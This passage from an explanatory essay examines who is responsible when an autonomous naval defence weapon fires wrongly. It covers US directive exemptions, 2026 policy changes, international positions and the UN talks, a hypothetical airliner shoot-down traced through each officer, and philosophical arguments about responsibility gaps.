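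The semi-autonomous category has a similar gap. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a flotilla of enemy vessels, and leave the weapon to find it. One example, from Just Security, is a formation of tanks that scatters before the weapons arrive. The problem is worse at sea. Boats moving at 30 knots for 20 minutes could be anywhere within 10 nautical miles of where the operator last saw them, and that circle may contain fishing boats. If the weapon hits one of those fishing boats, it is unclear how far the commander who approved the target group is responsible.

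### Does the exemption make sense for an uncrewed ship?

The 2012 exemption covered only crewed ships, vehicles and bases. Its rationale is that people may die if the ship waits for approval, and that doesn't apply when nobody is aboard. By the earlier estimate, an uncrewed $40 million ship that protects only itself should fire only if the probability that a contact is hostile is at least about 99 percent.

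In 2023 the Pentagon added an exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Unlike the exemption for crewed ships, it doesn't limit automatic fire to sudden or saturating attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot.

The original reasoning works better for an uncrewed ship that escorts a crewed one. The 2023 text covers both weapons on board crewed ships and "networked" defense of those ships, so an uncrewed escort could fire automatically at a missile heading for a carrier, and thousands of people might depend on the shot.

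Both exemptions assume that an operator can intervene, which on an uncrewed ship requires a working communications link. The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from picking new targets if communications failed. The Pentagon dropped that sentence from the 2023 policy, although a weapon that picks its own targets still doesn't count as semi-autonomous. Nobody could stop the weapon while the link is down, so a navy that wants the ship to fire when cut off should seek the senior review for that use, even though a lawyer could argue that a weapon designed for supervision remains "operator-supervised" during the outage.

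### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also requires national-security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals". By that definition a computer can't be part of the chain, so a person must be responsible for its shots. However, the passage that holds commanders accountable concerns censorship, surveillance and privacy, and adds little about wrong shots.

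The Pentagon had apparently not published a revision by 4 December, three months after the deadline. Readers relying on the 2023 text may want to check for a newer version. By law, the defense secretary must tell the defense committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, so the committees should learn of a revision even if the public doesn't.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the pace. Gallego (2026) told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident to get an ally to close its bases to American forces. One of his six questions was whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons crossing their territory. His concern about testing is reasonable,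 but the memorandum also calls for rigorous testing, so a lot depends on what the Pentagon writes.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill would put more of the safeguards into law. It would require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon and records of how it selected targets (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses, which could show how often officers stop a bad shot, something public records rarely show. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

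The Pentagon changed its doctrine for choosing targets. Bloomberg News reviewed the unpublished text, which was approved in April, and NDTV carried its report. The doctrine describes a future move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which resembles a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. It says that fast warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but that commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks.

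A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Aegis's Auto-Special mode does select and strike targets by itself once a captain activates it, so the statement is true only if the official didn't count Aegis as AI. The doctrine covers military targeting in general and describes a possible future, so it doesn't give a destroyer captain new permission.

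The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command wouldn't by itself settle who is responsible for a wrong shot. Hegseth announced on 30 September that a four-star officer would lead the command and that it would build and supply autonomous systems for all the services, according to The Straits Times. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to propose a commander by 7 January.

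The president can create the command under existing law, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the command's planned budget and buying powers may need legislation. Support in Congress looked uncertain in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If the command ever operated uncrewed ships alongside a fleet, the Navy would need to decide whether the command's officers or the fleet's could authorize those ships to fire.

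### Britain, China and the UN talks

Britain said in a 2022 policy paper that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Royal Navy ships carry Phalanx, which can fire without an order for each target, so the promise can't mean that a person must approve every shot. Britain has also argued that the existing law of war is enough without a new treaty.

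China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them narrowly. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it listed features such as no human control at any stage, no way to stop the weapon once started, and learning in ways that exceed human expectations. A ship's missile defence with a working hold-fire control wouldn't fit that description. Both China and Britain would allow supervised automatic defence, though Britain's position sounds more permissive. Neither document shows how officers on British or Chinese ships set their weapons.

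The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. At a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026.

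About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some formal sessions were also cancelled because of Russia's objections over procedure, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Some observers and former officers want states to be ready to negotiate elsewhere, where one country couldn't block an agreement. But if the main naval powers didn't join, the rules would apply to few of the most important ships.

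Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might allow most automated missile defence. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A system that fires only at incoming missiles would probably be legal under such a treaty, perhaps with limits on where and for how long a captain could use it. Automatic fire at crewed boats, and software that keeps learning at sea, would be much harder to justify.

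### Tracing one wrong shot

Suppose a captain has approved the earlier example rule, which lets the computer fire only at fast contacts below 100 m. Intelligence then warns of diving missiles, so the ship's weapons officer deletes the height limit and the captain approves the change. Weeks later, the TAO switches the rule on. An airliner with a failed transponder flies towards the ship at 250 m/s and a height of 10,000 m. When it is 25 km away, the computer fires within two seconds, and the interceptor destroys the airliner about 21 seconds later.

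| Who | What they did | What investigators would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons officer | Deleted the height limit | Did the officer test the new rule on an airliner that gave no IFF reply? |
| Captain | Approved the rule for use near an air route | Did the captain know about the route, or fail to ask? |
| TAO | Switched on the rule and supervised it | Could the TAO have recognised the airliner in time? |
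| Programmer | Wrote software that applied the rule | Did the software work as specified, and did its makers disclose known faults? |
| State | Deployed the ship and approved its weapons | Did the shot break international law, and what does the state owe the families? |

Once the airliner met the rule, the TAO had only two seconds before launch, and 21 more to order an abort. But an airliner at that height comes over the ship's horizon more than 400 km away, so the crew could have watched it for nearly 27 minutes. If nobody checked the airline timetable in that time, the short warning before launch is a weak excuse. A friendly fighter at 60 m would have been above the horizon for only about 88 seconds before the computer fired on it, so investigators should judge the TAO much less harshly for failing to catch that mistake.

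The weapons officer and the captain had weeks to consider the new rule, so they are more responsible than the tactical action officer (TAO) if they never asked what else would meet it. They would have a better defence if they had tested the rule thoroughly and the failure came from something they couldn't have foreseen.

The programmer is responsible for faults in the software, but here the software followed the rule correctly. A court is unlikely to examine the programmer's work in any case. Families of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 1992, largely because American law bars claims arising from combat.

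A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. It may pay compensation without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims of Flight 655. When Turkish sailors sued over the missiles that USS Saratoga fired at Muavenet, the appeals court held that the dispute was a political question that courts couldn't decide.

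### Does automation leave nobody answerable?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a wrong shot by an autonomous weapon can leave no one responsible. He reasoned that programmers can't fairly answer for behaviour they couldn't predict, that commanders can't answer for behaviour they couldn't control, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong.

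The legal doctrine of command responsibility covers less than its name suggests. It makes commanders criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A computer can't commit a crime, and an honest mistake about a target is usually not a war crime even when a person makes it. A captain could still be guilty of committing a crime personally, for example by activating a rule knowing that it would make the system fire on airliners.

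Navies also hold captains to account outside the criminal courts. Under Druggan's principle, the captain is responsible for every weapon the ship fires, even if no one has committed a crime. A navy can remove a captain from command for approving a badly tested rule, just as it can for running a ship aground.

Sparrow's argument therefore doesn't fit the airliner example. The computer applied conditions that two officers had chosen and could read, and an inquiry could trace the mistake to the deleted height limit. The argument is stronger against software that has learned to classify targets. A captain may know only that the software was right 99.9 percent of the time in tests, and nobody may be able to explain why it mistook the airliner for a missile. The people who chose to install and activate it would still be responsible, but for accepting a risk rather than for a mistake they could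 have corrected.

Responsibility for a wrong shot should be settled in advance. If a system averages one false engagement every ten years, a ship has about a 5 percent chance of at least one during a six-month deployment. A captain may therefore follow every instruction and still have a false engagement. When that happens, the officials who accepted the ten-year figure should answer for it, and the state should compensate the victims without first having to find someone to punish.

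In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test for meaningful human control. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person involved must understand both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. The original rule partly met the first condition, because its height limit reflected a reason to spare airliners. The second condition would not be met if the captain approved the change without understanding its effect.

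### Blame without control

Appointing a supervisor doesn't solve the problem if the supervisor can't act in time. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

A TAO who has three seconds to object and no earlier warning can't make a considered decision. In the earlier breakdown of a crew's response, the TAO needed three seconds just to notice a new track and five more to choose what to do. The 2023 directive requires that operators be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but sets no minimum time.

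An inquiry should hold each person responsible for what they could have known and changed at the time. A tactical action officer who ignored a recognisable airliner for 20 minutes deserves blame. One who first saw the contact three seconds before launch does not, and the inquiry should then look at whoever decided that three seconds was enough. If supervisors hardly ever stop a wrong shot in drills, the navy should stop counting their veto as a safeguard and approve the system only if it would be acceptable with nobody able to intervene.

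Officers also know that a navy may punish them for holding fire. The captain and TAO of USS Stark received reprimands and left the Navy, while nobody aboard USS Vincennes was punished for shooting down the airliner. Two cases don't prove a general bias, but an officer could reasonably conclude from them that firing is safer for their career.

*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a recent memorandum similarly requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memorandum mainly addresses slow approvals for buying and fielding those weapons, and it doesn't govern a destroyer's decision to fire. If a navy adopted the same practice for its ships, it would need to record cases where a wrong shot was narrowly avoided just as carefully. Otherwise, its files would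 record an officer's correct refusal to shoot only as a delay.
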